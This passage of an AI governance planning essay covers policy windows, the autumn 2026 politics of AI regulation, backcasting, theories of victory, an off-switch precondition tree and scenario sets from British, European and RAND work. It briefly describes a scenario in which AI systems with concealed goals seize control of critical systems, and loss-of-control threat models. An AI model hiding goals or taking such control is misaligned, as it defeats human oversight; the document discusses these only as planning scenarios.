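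How people frame a problem affects which proposal fits. A city can buy some special vans if it treats wheelchair users' access to transport as a transport problem, but has to refit its buses and subways if it treats access as a civil rights issue. Similarly, if an AI agent broke into a computer network, officials could treat the incident as a security lapse, a defective product or an early loss of control. Each framing would bring in a different agency and remedy.

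Policy windows close quickly. Bill Clinton made health care reform a priority of his 1992 campaign, but the window closed when his administration failed to pass its bill. Sometimes a window closes for reasons unrelated to the proposal. In 1963 John F. Kennedy offered to turn the Apollo programme into a joint expedition with the Soviet Union, and Nikita Khrushchev was eager to accept. Kennedy's assassination that autumn ended the best chance of an agreement.

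The theory is better at explaining a window afterwards than at predicting one. It doesn't provide an estimate of how often windows open, and Perry and Uuk don't settle whether it applies to international agreements. It is useful in practice for showing which stream is missing. For example, a group with a finished bill and an indifferent public gains little from polishing the bill, while another awareness campaign is a waste of money if the public is already alarmed and nobody has drafted anything.

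### Scheduled windows and crises

Elections, summits and annual budgets have known dates, so planners can count backwards from them. Those who use the time to build a coalition, learn the procedure, and negotiate a text detailed enough to close the loopholes are more likely to succeed. In a sudden crisis, the advantage goes to people who already have a finished draft and the trust of someone in power, especially if the draft relies on existing authority. In the late 1990s, for instance, European campaigners used a series of crises to win a de facto moratorium on genetically modified crops. Campaigners against "killer robots" had no such crisis in the mid-2000s, and disarmament groups turned them away because the subject seemed too speculative.

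CFG suspects that meaningful international cooperation on AI may become feasible only after serious incidents, since governments distrust each other and cannot verify what goes on inside a data centre. Some planners go further and plan around an expected crisis, as in the proposal "The Scramble". The danger is that a crisis favours whatever proposal is ready, including a bad one. The program AlphaGo's 2016 victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol was a "Sputnik moment" that set off much discussion of AI's future, especially in China. Perry and Uuk warn that framing such events wrongly can feed an arms race.

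Planners can estimate how often to expect a crisis, though not when the next one will come. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, counts at least one surge of public alarm about AI safety a year since a 2023 open letter called for a pause in large AI experiments. If surges arrive at random once a year on average, the chance of at least one is 39 per cent in the next six months, 63 per cent in a year and 86 per cent in two. The count is informal, and many surges will pass without creating an opportunity to change policy, but the odds still justify finishing a draft policy before anyone asks for it.

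### The autumn of 2026

According to Sinha, two events triggered the surge in September 2026. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was involved in a security incident, and the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned, warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then urged the industry to pace itself. *Trump rejects calls to slow AI as Amodei urges global limits* (Ingham, 2026) reported on 13 September that the president had refused a slowdown but thought that guardrails could be added. A day later Trump dismissed guardrails too, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (CBS News, 2026).

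On 29 September Trump announced that he and the leaders of several AI companies had signed an accord. According to Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), the accord includes internal and external reviews of the technology. The announcement came sixteen days after Ingham's report, so a group that needed three months to draft a standard for external reviews would have missed the signing.

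The midterm elections on 3 November changed the politics stream. Trump's party lost seats, and an interview soon afterwards covered both the losses and AI (CBS News, *60 Minutes Transcript*, 2026). *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) quotes him as saying, "I don't mind guardrails." He was open to working with Democrats on them, provided that regulation did not put the United States well behind China.

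Eleven days later, at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Trump seemed to have changed his position again, but reports differ on what kind of regulation he opposed. Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) reports that he opposed "globalist regulation", which would leave room for American laws. Prokerala's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on White House pool reports, has "robust regulation", which would leave much less. No new order or bill came with the speech in either version, so one adjective isn't enough reason for a planner to rewrite a roadmap.

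The president's position changed less than his wording. Throughout the autumn he rejected slowing down, resisted international rules and accepted reviews that companies could tolerate. Part of this pattern was visible in advance. On 1 September, eleven weeks before Shenzhen, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that Washington would press the G20 countries not to create new AI oversight bodies before their December summit in Miami. The reason for the position is harder to establish, because fear of China and Burry's economic motive would lead to nearly the same behaviour. An agreement that slowed both countries equally would distinguish the two motives, because a president worried about China might sign it, but one who depended on data-centre construction would not.

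Perry and Uuk had anticipated another part of the pattern in 2019. They thought it pointless to propose a larger role for the United Nations to a nationalistic administration, and more promising to propose cooperation between two countries on reducing accidents. In September 2026 Axios reported that the United States and China had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and open a channel for AI incidents. Their rivalry continued, however. Days before President Xi Jinping's speech in Shenzhen, the United States moved to stop several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). Xi used the speech to call for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). China gave up little by making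 this call, so it is weaker evidence of what Beijing would accept than a working incident channel would be.

France launched the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, while the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. The French government could therefore get American companies to sign without the US government's agreement, but only by accepting a weak text. Signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", without deadlines or common limits on risk.

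How much of this could a planner have foreseen on 1 September?

| Event | What was foreseeable | Useful preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Surge of alarm in September | That one was likely within a year, but not the month | A finished standard for external reviews |
| Accord with companies | Its voluntary form, but not its date | Contacts in the companies' legal and safety teams |
| Midterm elections | The date, but not the result | Drafts that either party could sponsor |
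| Rejection of global rules | Nearly all of it | Moving effort from global bodies to bilateral talks |
| US–China incident channel | That it was easier to agree on than a treaty | A definition of which incidents to report |

The preparation in the last row is still worth doing, because a channel is of little use until both sides agree on what to send through it. The next scheduled opportunity for a domestic reporting rule is the new Congress, which meets in January 2027.

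### The case that institutions set the pace

All of this work treats governments and companies as the means of steering a technology that advances at its own speed. By contrast, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think that how quickly people and organisations change will determine how fast AI transforms society, though they accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly.

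Kapoor and colleagues chart people by how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks between a capability and its effects. Many AI executives take the potential seriously but not the bottlenecks, because they expect superintelligence to remove them. Kapoor and colleagues also put some of the industry's fiercest critics there, because those critics see slowing AI as the main way to stay safe. People in the opposite corner understand bottlenecks well but treat existing professions and rules as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want more work in the neglected corner that takes both seriously.

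Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Some enthusiasts expect AI to cure nearly all diseases soon. Sceptics reply that clinical trials would still take years, and end the argument there. Kapoor and colleagues would go on to ask how to make testing faster. If a hypothetical drug takes three years to discover and seven to test, AI that makes discovery ten times faster saves 2.7 years, while a reform that halves testing time saves 3.5 years without any AI.

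In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that adoption in safety-critical fields lags decades behind invention. One of their examples is a sepsis prediction tool that looked accurate in its developer's own tests but did far worse in hospitals.

If they are right, a roadmap should focus more on drug regulators, hospital boards, courts and bank supervisors, and less on the White House and a handful of AI companies. Money would go to reforming institutions and to resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence. For example, a water company that can run its pumps by hand is safer whichever AI system an attacker uses. Because this work is spread over thousands of organisations, no single veto can stop it, but it also can't be finished in a few months.

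AI may speed up its own adoption. A capable system could connect itself to a hospital's old records, draft the application to the regulator and train the staff. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start, which avoids having to reform existing ones. These arguments are weakest where the law requires human consent or a period of observation. For example, a trial of a drug's effects after two years still has to follow patients for two years.

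AI research is a harder case for Kapoor and colleagues, because an AI company can adopt its own models as soon as they work, without asking a regulator or persuading a cautious profession. CFG expects the resulting feedback to intensify and then perhaps spread to biotechnology, materials and energy. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing this possibility, and they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents wrote. But METR's estimate that Anthropic is advancing about twice as fast as before suggests that models can speed up research considerably without being able to write a good paper on their own.

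The two sides may therefore each be right about different dangers, which fits the RAND review's advice to time jobs policy and safety policy separately. A planner worried mainly about jobs can give more weight to hospitals, schools and employers, while one worried about loss of control still needs to consider the White House and the companies. Slow institutions are also a reason to start reform early, since AI will keep advancing in the meantime.

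### Leaders who don't calculate

Perry and Uuk agree with a common objection to models of this kind, that leaders don't weigh costs and benefits. In the theory they use, governments are "organized anarchies", with vague goals, overlapping responsibilities and too little time. More information doesn't always help. For example, a minister can learn from research how AIDS spreads and still not know whether to treat it as a medical, educational, political or moral issue.

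A model can represent such people without assuming that they calculate. Busy legislators often copy a few colleagues and experts whom they trust, so the model should include these trusted people and the planner should talk to them first. Beliefs also differ in how easily they change. Perry and Uuk describe three levels of belief, which are deep convictions about human nature and the role of government, broad policy views that follow from those convictions, and opinions about procedures and rules. Bargaining can usually change only the third. An advocate is unlikely to persuade Trump that the race with China doesn't matter, but might persuade him that outside reviewers should see an AI model before its release.

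Perry and Uuk also describe tactics for manipulating officials, such as presenting an option as a way to avoid a loss. A group that needs officials to listen in every crisis has good reason to use these tactics sparingly, because officials may remember being manipulated.

The simplest way to model an erratic leader is to estimate the odds of their decisions rather than their motives. Suppose a president has a 1 per cent chance of adopting a reporting rule in an ordinary month. In a month with a crisis, the chance rises to 30 per cent, but only if a finished draft of the rule is ready. With one crisis a year on average, the chance of adoption within a year is about 34 per cent with a draft and 11 per cent without. If the chance in a crisis is only 10 per cent, the draft still raises the yearly figure to 19 per cent. These numbers are guesses, but a planner can improve them by counting how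 often past crises produced a rule. The planner can then decide whether to pay for the draft without knowing what the president thinks.

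## Working backwards from a desired end state

A planner can use models of AI progress and of politics to estimate what is likely to happen and which proposals could be adopted, but must still choose which outcome to aim for. A planner who relies on the models alone will tend to pick whatever looks achievable next. In backcasting, the planner instead starts by describing a desired future and then works backwards to the steps it requires.

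### Where backcasting comes from

In the 1970s, energy forecasters projected past growth in demand and concluded that countries would need many more large fossil-fuel and nuclear power stations. The American energy analyst Amory Lovins started instead from a society that used little energy, much of it renewable, and worked back to the policies that could produce it. John Robinson's *Energy backcasting* (1982) named the method backcasting and turned Lovins's principles into a sequence of steps. His *Futures under glass* (1990) proposed using it for changes over 20 to 100 years in any area of human activity. In Robinson's definition, quoted by The Cynefin Co, planners work backwards from the end-point to determine "the physical feasibility of that future" and the policies needed to reach it.

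Damsø, Christensen and Kjær (2014), in *Back to the Future*, list Robinson's six steps, which amount to the following:

1. Decide what the study is for.
2. Specify the goals, constraints and targets that define the end.
3. Describe the present system.
4. Specify the conditions that planners cannot influence, such as population growth.
5. Construct a scenario that connects the present to the end.
6. Analyse its social, economic and environmental effects, and revise it if it turns out to be infeasible or harmful.

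Damsø and colleagues applied a version of this to Zealand, a Danish region of 17 municipalities. The goal was for the region to run entirely on its own renewable energy in 2050. Zealand's energy demand was 96 petajoules (PJ) in 2008, and they projected it would reach 187 PJ by 2050 without intervention. Local renewable sources could supply at most 129 PJ, so the region cannot reach the goal without saving at least 58 PJ. Known savings measures could cut demand to 75 PJ, so the region needs a little over half of those savings, and somewhat more to allow for energy lost in conversion.

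Working backwards from the desired end state showed that reaching it required saving energy. A planner who started from the forecast of 187 PJ might have looked mainly for more supply. The method still depends on forecasts, such as this one. Nor does it give planners the power to carry out the plan. Zealand has no significant formal authority over energy planning, so municipalities, utilities and state agencies would have to do that.

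### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, suggested "nearcasting", which means answering strategic questions on the assumption that the key events happen in a world much like today's. He proposed it because many actions that would help if AI develops one way would do harm if it develops another way.

Karnofsky's nearcast imagines a company, Magma, whose leaders have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within a year. Magma trains its systems by methods similar to those of 2022, rewarding behaviour that people approve of. It can hold back a system for 6 to 24 months without a less careful rival releasing a similar one. Karnofsky then considers what Magma and an imaginary international agency should do.

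The exercise keeps the problem concrete and covers the case in which people would have the least time to think. Planners can also repeat it every year and learn from how their answers change. Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He also expected the real transition to be less abrupt than the one in the story.

The assumption that advanced AI will arrive soon looks more realistic now than it did in 2022. AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so a nearcast is now almost a forecast. The assumption about delay looks less realistic, because Chinese developers are only about seven months behind and an American company could not wait two years without some agreement with them.

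A nearcast can help a company decide how to behave in a crisis, but it doesn't include a lasting condition to aim for afterwards. A backcast has such a condition but often no deadline, so planners can use each to correct the other. Wiblin says that Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, no longer thinks useful work is hard to find and sees plenty of concrete tasks for people with all kinds of skills, but someone still has to choose among those tasks.

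### What counts as an end state

An end state is the lasting condition of the world that a plan aims to reach. In 2024 the research group Convergence Analysis argued that AI governance should aim for "existential security", in which the risk that AI destroys humanity or its long-term prospects is negligible, either indefinitely or long enough for people to plan their future carefully. A theory of victory combines an end state with a plausible path to it. Convergence Analysis compares this approach to chess, where beginners often find it easier to learn one good arrangement of their pieces than to memorise every trap.

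Convergence Analysis judges a theory of victory by five criteria:

- The end state is secure, with an expected time to failure of several hundreds or thousands of years.
- It keeps humanity's options open, so that people can correct a mediocre future.
- The path is plausible. Persuading every AI company to stop voluntarily tomorrow is not.
- The path prescribes action. Hoping that AI runs into a technical barrier does not.
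- The theory holds up across plausible scenarios, which may mean pursuing different ends in different circumstances.

The end state needs such a long time to failure because small annual risks accumulate. If the chance of catastrophe is 1 per cent every year, the chance of a catastrophe within a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent, so an end state with that annual risk would not be stable.

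| Constant yearly risk | Expected time to failure | Chance of catastrophe within a century |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 years | 63% |
| 0.2% | 500 years | 18% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 years | 10% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 years | 1% |

The lower end of Convergence Analysis's standard, an average of 500 years to failure, is laxer than it sounds because it still means nearly a one-in-five chance of catastrophe in the first hundred years.

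Convergence Analysis also rejects managing risk as a continual process, arguing that any risk that isn't negligible makes catastrophe almost certain eventually. This need not hold if the risk keeps falling. If it starts at 1 per cent a year and halves every ten years, the total chance of catastrophe never exceeds about 18 per cent. A planner can therefore accept an end state with some risk, provided that people keep reducing that risk.

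Convergence Analysis compares three theories of victory without choosing between them:

| End state | Path | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Moratorium: nobody develops AI beyond an agreed threshold | International agreement and control over compute | Each country has strong reasons to break it |
| "AI leviathan": one well-controlled AI system, or an agency equipped with it, prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI | One developer gets there first, or several build it together | Mistakes in its design could be permanent |
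| Defensive acceleration: defensive uses of AI stay ahead of attacks | Governments fund defensive technology and discourage offensive technology | People often can't tell in advance which is which |

Convergence Analysis suggests rejecting a leviathan if the first such system is more likely to pursue harmful aims than a moratorium is to succeed. The planner should instead compare the chance of harmful aims with the chance that a moratorium fails. If the system has a 30 per cent chance of pursuing harmful aims and a moratorium has a 20 per cent chance of success, a planner following the suggested rule would reject the leviathan, even though it would work 70 per cent of the time and the moratorium only 20 per cent. The planner should then add the leviathan's other dangers, such as permanent rule by whoever controls it, to the chance of harmful aims.

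### Two attempts with AI

*Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn et al., 2025) describes a workshop that combined backcasting with history, held by RAND and the Long Run Institute in Washington on 12 June 2024. The twelve participants included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. The organisers gave them two happy versions of 2045 and deliberately left out catastrophes. In "Rising Choir", an open-source AI tool collects public opinion and lets billions of people take part directly in decisions. In "The Singularis", AI systems allocate resources, and people with and without technological enhancements live in harmony.

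Two groups, one for each scenario, each imagined having written a best-selling book in 2045 explaining how its scenario came about, starting with the key actions of 2025 to 2030. A journalist interviewed a representative of each group about the book. Over lunch, Long Run Institute staff presented three historical cases: machines that displaced workers, the booms and busts around technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. The groups then reworked their stories.

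In the morning, the Rising Choir group mostly disputed its scenario, doubting for example that AI would make the world economy twenty times larger. The Singularis group traced a path to its scenario. Patients would demand AI implants for chronic diseases, regulators would approve them, and the treatments would gradually turn into enhancements. After the history lesson, both groups talked more broadly about institutions, regulation and investment. Lempert and colleagues think the historical cases contributed to this change, but they did not formally evaluate the cases' effect. Every participant heard the history at the same point in the day, so a second session without the history might have had the same effect. Lempert and colleagues suggest comparing workshops with and without historical cases.

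The workshop produced broad themes, such as rethinking competition law for AI and cooperating internationally on regulation. It did not produce specific, dated actions.

Researchers in Hungary ran a longer exercise in the summer of 2022, with a panel of people from business, universities and civil society whose work involved AI or other technology. On the first day, the panel wrote headlines from an ideal future, which the researchers combined into a single vision for the panel to revise. On the second day, small groups set goals for 2060 in four areas, then steps for 2050, 2040 and 2025. The researchers then mapped the connections between the factors discussed. Individual well-being was at the centre of the map, and ten other factors directly influenced it. The researchers classed factors as preconditions if they influenced others but nothing influenced them. These included human oversight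 of AI's development, open-source technology and respect for the planet's limits.

This exercise produced dated steps, but they jump from 2025 to 2040, and most forecasts used in AI planning put the decisive events between those years. The researchers' policy recommendations were about how to think about AI, such as combining technical and social concepts and repeating exercises of this kind, so no ministry could start on them as a programme of work. The preconditions were closer to the panel's convictions than to findings, because nobody checked whether the ideal future could come about without them.

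Officials who run such sessions may get similar results. *Backcasting*, a British government worksheet for facilitators, gives small groups an hour to describe how the present differs from their preferred future, under headings such as politics, economics and technology. An hour is enough time to list differences, but not to do the kind of calculation that showed how much energy Zealand had to save.

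### From scenarios to research questions

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) came closer to a list of work to be done. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and they regard human extinction as the default result of building superintelligence soon. They describe four scenarios for how the world might respond to advanced AI. For each, they consider what would make it viable, its main difficulties, how people could reduce those difficulties or switch to another strategy, and what a successful end would look like. This gave them about 400 research questions. The table shows one line of reasoning for each scenario.

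| Scenario | What it depends on | Research question |
|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt: countries build the means to stop dangerous AI development, and eventually use them | Governments can monitor the computers that matter | How much compute will frontier AI need, and what must governments monitor after a halt? |
| US National Project: the American government races to build advanced AI and control its development worldwide | The United States stays ahead of every rival | How can anyone measure the lead? |
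| Light-Touch: private companies develop AI with little government intervention, much as today | Dangerous capabilities don't spread to malicious users | How can companies protect their models and algorithms from theft? |
| Threat of Sabotage: countries hold each other back by threatening to disrupt AI projects | Rivals can see and damage each other's projects | Will security be strong enough to stop terrorists but weak enough to let other countries in? |

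Barnett and Scher favour the Off Switch and Halt, the only scenario they rate as having a low risk of losing control of AI. They have seen no credible account of how Light-Touch could remain stable. These ratings are judgements, and someone who expects AI to be easier to control would rate the National Project higher. The research questions are useful to supporters of either the Halt or the National Project, since the latter also need to measure the American lead.

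The answer to the question about compute could change the whole plan. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 chips today. If software efficiency kept growing fivefold a year, as in METR's starting values, 100 chips would be enough in a little over four years. If efficiency only doubled each year, it would take ten years. A halt that covered only large data centres would fail at about the point when 100 chips were enough, so governments that wanted a longer halt would also have to restrict research on algorithms or monitor much smaller computers.

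Barnett and Scher acknowledge that many of their questions are one or two steps away from well-defined projects. Their agenda provides research tasks, but to turn it into a roadmap, a planner also has to decide which preconditions to work on.

### A precondition tree

A planner can work backwards by drawing a tree, with the end state at the top and its preconditions below. In the example here, an off switch, the end state is that whenever the United States and China jointly decide to stop frontier AI training, it stops worldwide within 30 days and stays stopped until both agree to resume. The following five conditions all seem necessary, but each could be met by any one of several routes.

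- **The two governments can reach a joint decision quickly.** They could set up a council by treaty, pass matching laws that take effect after the same event, or rely on an agreement between their leaders.
- **Each can lawfully order its companies to stop.** It could pass a new law, use existing emergency powers, or write the obligation into permits for data centres.
- **Each can find the computers that matter.** It could keep a register of chip sales, require reports from data-centre operators, or combine satellite pictures with electricity records.
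- **Each can detect whether the other has carried on.** It could send inspectors, attach monitoring devices to chips, or use its intelligence services.
- **No third country continues the work.** The two powers could persuade other countries to join, cut off their chips, or threaten to disrupt their data centres.

Confusing a necessary condition with one of several routes to it can badly distort estimates of a plan's chances. Suppose, for illustration, that a plan has five necessary conditions and every route to them has an independent 40 per cent chance of working. With one route per condition, all five would hold about 1 per cent of the time. With three routes per condition, each condition has a 78 per cent chance, and all five hold about 30 per cent of the time. If one condition then loses two of its routes, the overall chance falls to 15 per cent. Planners should therefore look for the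 condition with the fewest workable routes. Real routes are less independent, because one hostile president could block several at once, so the true chance would be lower than calculated.

Nearcasting can show which conditions need attention now. Suppose both governments decided to stop in April 2027. They could at least talk through their new channel for AI incidents. But President Biden's reporting order is gone, so American officials would have to find another legal power within days. The verification trial outlined earlier would have just begun, so each side would rely mainly on its intelligence services.

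Working backwards from a halt suggests two actions worth taking before there is any political support for one. Lawyers at a research institute could draft a stop order under existing emergency powers by March 2027 and note any gaps in those powers that only Congress can fill. The Commerce Department could start collecting the locations of large groups of chips, because chips that change hands without a record will be hard to trace later. Working out how late each action could safely start requires a separate calculation.

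### Objections

Backcasting is easiest when participants already agree on the end state. An earlier RAND study, Road to Zero, brought together people committed to eliminating traffic deaths in the United States. Participants in the AI workshop had no shared idea of a good future with AI, so the organisers had to give them one.

Planners can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a narrower goal. Barnett and Scher argue that even people who doubt the need for a halt should want humanity to be able to call one, because the monitoring it requires would also help against terrorism and other threats. Some people will still object, since a government that can stop all AI training can also decide who is allowed to resume it.

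Another way is to work backwards from several end states and see which preconditions they share. Convergence Analysis likewise prefers actions that support more than one theory of victory. Protecting AI models from criminals and terrorists helps in all four of MIRI's scenarios. Protecting them from foreign intelligence services would help a US National Project but undermine the Threat of Sabotage, which depends on countries being able to see into each other's projects. A funder who hasn't chosen between these end states can pay for protection against criminals and terrorists now, as far as engineers can separate it from protection against intelligence services, and wait before paying for the latter.

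People also overstate what is necessary. After the Second World War, Albert Einstein argued that world government was the only tolerable way to deal with nuclear weapons, because the alternatives were preventive war and a world of nuclear-armed states. There is still no world government, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This doesn't prove Einstein wrong, though. If the risk of nuclear catastrophe had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the world would have had a 46 per cent chance of reaching 2026 without one.

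Since history seldom settles such claims, planners can test them by asking someone who dislikes the plan to describe a plausible way of reaching the end without a supposedly necessary step. In the off-switch example, a critic might point out that company engineers could report a secret training run, so governments might not need to find every computer themselves. If that is plausible, finding the computers becomes one way to detect a breach rather than a separate requirement.

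The remaining objection is that a distant end state gives little guidance on what to do this year. Robinson designed backcasting for changes over decades, a timescale that suits power stations better than AI models. Some strategists would leave late-stage questions to later researchers, who will be able to put in far more work. A reply to *Which questions can't we punt*, a forum post about such priorities, points out that nobody can be sure this work will happen. If there is a 50 per cent chance that later researchers will do a hundred times as much work, the value of working on the question now falls by about half, rather than to a hundredth.

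A vague end state seems to be a bigger problem than a distant one. Zealand's end state was 42 years from the study's starting point, but it limited how much energy the region could use, so planners could work out that savings were necessary. "Human flourishing in 2045" rules out almost nothing that a government might do this year, whereas "training stops within 30 days of a decision" rules out any plan in which Congress starts debating the necessary powers after the decision.

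## Comparing actions across many possible futures

Working backwards shows what an end state requires, but not how fast AI will advance or how governments will behave along the way. An action that helps in one future can be useless or harmful in another, so scenario planners judge actions against several plausible futures instead of one forecast. They look for robust actions, which do acceptably well across those futures, and separate them from contingent actions, which are worth taking only if particular assumptions hold.

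Convergence Analysis recommends scenario planning partly because forecasters have done badly on AI. The forecasting site Metaculus held a tournament on AI progress in 2019, and the predictions only narrowly beat chance. In a later tournament, AI specialists and forecasters with strong records debated the risk of extinction from AI for months, and the two groups' estimates did not converge. Planners still need forecasts when an action works in some futures and fails in others, because someone has to judge which futures are more likely, but scenario planning helps them identify which forecast they need.

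### How scenarios multiply

Planners build scenarios from parameters, which are uncertain features of the world that affect which action is best. They give each parameter a few possible values, and each combination of values is a scenario. The economist Anton Korinek used one parameter with three values: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about 5 years. Anthropic has considered three levels of difficulty for making AI safe. Combining the two parameters gives 3 × 3 = 9 scenarios, which a planner can go through one at a time.

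Convergence Analysis puts the limit for this kind of reasoning at around four to six parameters. Hua and Belfield reached that limit with five, in a study of how well the European Union could enforce competition law under different kinds of AI development. Four of the parameters had three values and one had six, which makes 486 combinations. Kilian and colleagues used 14 parameters and got 15,116,544 combinations, which would take one person about 29 years to consider at one minute each, day and night.

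There are several ways to reduce the number of futures to compare, and each has a drawback. Hua and Belfield examined one parameter at a time, which misses effects that appear only when parameters combine. For example, a planner might prefer human-level AI to arrive later if it is hard to control, but sooner if it is easy to control and would cure diseases. Kilian and colleagues asked experts for forecasts on each parameter and used a computer to find four scenarios that captured the main clusters of answers. Those scenarios are only as good as the forecasts, which scenario planners were trying not to rely on. An influence diagram, like the one Clarke and colleagues built, keeps all the parameters, but a mistake in its arrows can make every result wrong.

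### The British scenarios

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates a set of scenarios that officials and more than 70 experts created in 2023. The original team chose five "critical uncertainties" and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. It compared every pair of outcomes and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

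The 2026 version has six uncertainties: AI capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. It scores each from 1 to 5, which gives 15,625 possible combinations. The five new scenarios are a tiny sample of these.

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperform people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Little growth, limited job losses, most harms contained |
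| Open Frontier | The same | Open models nearly match closed ones, and attackers generally outpace defenders |
| Augmented Growth | Match most people at most cognitive tasks | An economic boom in which people stay involved in most work |
| Transformation Economy | The same | Widespread job losses, with most profits going overseas |
| Take-Off | Outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | AI systems with concealed goals gain control over critical systems |

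The scenarios assume no intervention by the British government and come without probabilities. Officials can therefore use them to test almost any policy, but they have to supply the policy. Suppose an employment ministry plans to retrain displaced office workers for other office jobs. The plan works in Augmented Growth, where many new roles appear. In Slow Burn it needs to be small, because few people lose their jobs and few new roles emerge. In Transformation Economy it fails, because AI can do most of what a remote worker does and the trainees would be preparing for jobs that are also disappearing. The ministry might therefore add longer-lasting income support, and would have to work out how to pay for it while the profits go abroad. The test improves the plan because the plan is specific. A general goal such as "support workers through change" would pass in all five futures, so testing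 it would not show the ministry what to change.

The Government Office for Science generally assumes that more capable AI will be more widely adopted, though it acknowledges that this may not happen. None of its five scenarios combines very capable AI with slow adoption. Kapoor and colleagues expect roughly that combination, so an official who shares their view would have to add a sixth scenario.

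### The European scenarios and policy options

CFG began with 25 parameters that could change major decisions about AI. It kept nine that were fairly independent of each other and turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can speed up the whole process of AI research at least threefold, or whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one. The nine questions give 512 combinations, while all 25 would have given more than 33 million.

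The team then removed combinations that it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, starting with pairs of answers. Ruling out one pair removes 128 of the 512 combinations. For instance, CFG decided that the United States and China would not start an all-out AI race unless AI could already automate AI research. That judgement is open to question, since a government might start racing because it expects AI to gain that ability.

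CFG also left out futures in which powerful open models are available and nobody misuses them on a large scale. It thought such futures plausible but less relevant to policy. If someone uses the scenarios to test a ban on open models, the ban will look better than it should, because the set has too few futures in which a ban would do only harm.

The remaining combinations became the five scenarios in CFG's *The future of AI*, each with two endings. In Plateau, AI reaches technical limits and settles into narrower uses. In Big AI, a few companies dominate. Arms Race describes rivalry between the United States and China, and Diplomacy describes international cooperation after a serious incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk. In Takeoff, AI automates its own development. Plateau is already out of date because it has progress flattening by late 2026, but METR found in November that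 time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. A plateau could still come later, so a planner should move the scenario's dates before reusing it.

CFG's *AI Preparedness* uses the scenarios to choose policies for Europe. Evaluators scored more than forty options on urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the five futures. They also stated their confidence in each option and picked their ten favourites. Twenty options survived, six of which CFG considers very urgent:

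- unify the EU's capital markets, so that AI companies can raise money across borders;
- hire AI specialists into government at close to industry pay;
- speed up permits for data centres in special zones;
- deploy AI-powered cyber defence across critical infrastructure;
- fund research on making AI models harder to misuse;
- invest in basic research on AI safety.

These are much more specific than the themes that came out of the RAND workshop, but they are not yet a roadmap. The entry on capital markets, for example, names the laws to harmonise and assigns the job to the European Commission and the member states. It doesn't give a date or a first step, and it spreads responsibility across 27 national governments. CFG rates the proposal low on political tractability and high on difficulty, but considers unified markets essential in Takeoff, when Europe would have to mobilise money quickly.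 An action that seems to work in every scenario can still take too long to help in the fastest one. If the reform takes as long as the AI Act did, and AI research is largely automated within two years, the markets will not be ready.

Hiring specialists is easier to turn into an action. A roadmap might include a plan for the European AI Office to hire 40 engineers by September 2027, under a named exemption from EU pay scales. An official could start on that now, and anyone could check whether it had happened.

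CFG warns governments against adopting only some of its options, because the options depend on one another. A joint European AI laboratory, for instance, would need the computing power from the special zones. But if the plan needed all twenty options and each had an independent 90 per cent chance of being in place on time, the plan would have only a 12 per cent chance of succeeding. Planners would do better to start with the options that are useful on their own.

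CFG also deliberately prioritised robust and tractable options over those that suit only one scenario. This leaves out most contingent actions, such as emergency powers for use during a takeoff, though a government may need them in the most dangerous future.

### Robust Decision Making

Five scenarios can miss the combination of circumstances in which a plan fails. Robust Decision Making, which RAND (2003) set out in a book on long-term policy, uses a computer to search for that combination. The steps, as described by Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, are as follows:

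1. The people involved agree on their goals, the available actions and the main uncertainties.
2. Analysts run a proposed plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, each time with different assumptions.
3. They use statistics to find what distinguishes the futures in which the plan fails.
4. They revise the plan to deal with those futures, compare the costs, and run it again.

RAND did this in 2007 for a water agency in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on 75 per cent more groundwater and 600 per cent more recycled water, and ignored climate change. Analysts tested the plan in 200 futures and counted it as a failure in any future where the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20 per cent above the original estimate. The plan failed in nearly 120 of them.

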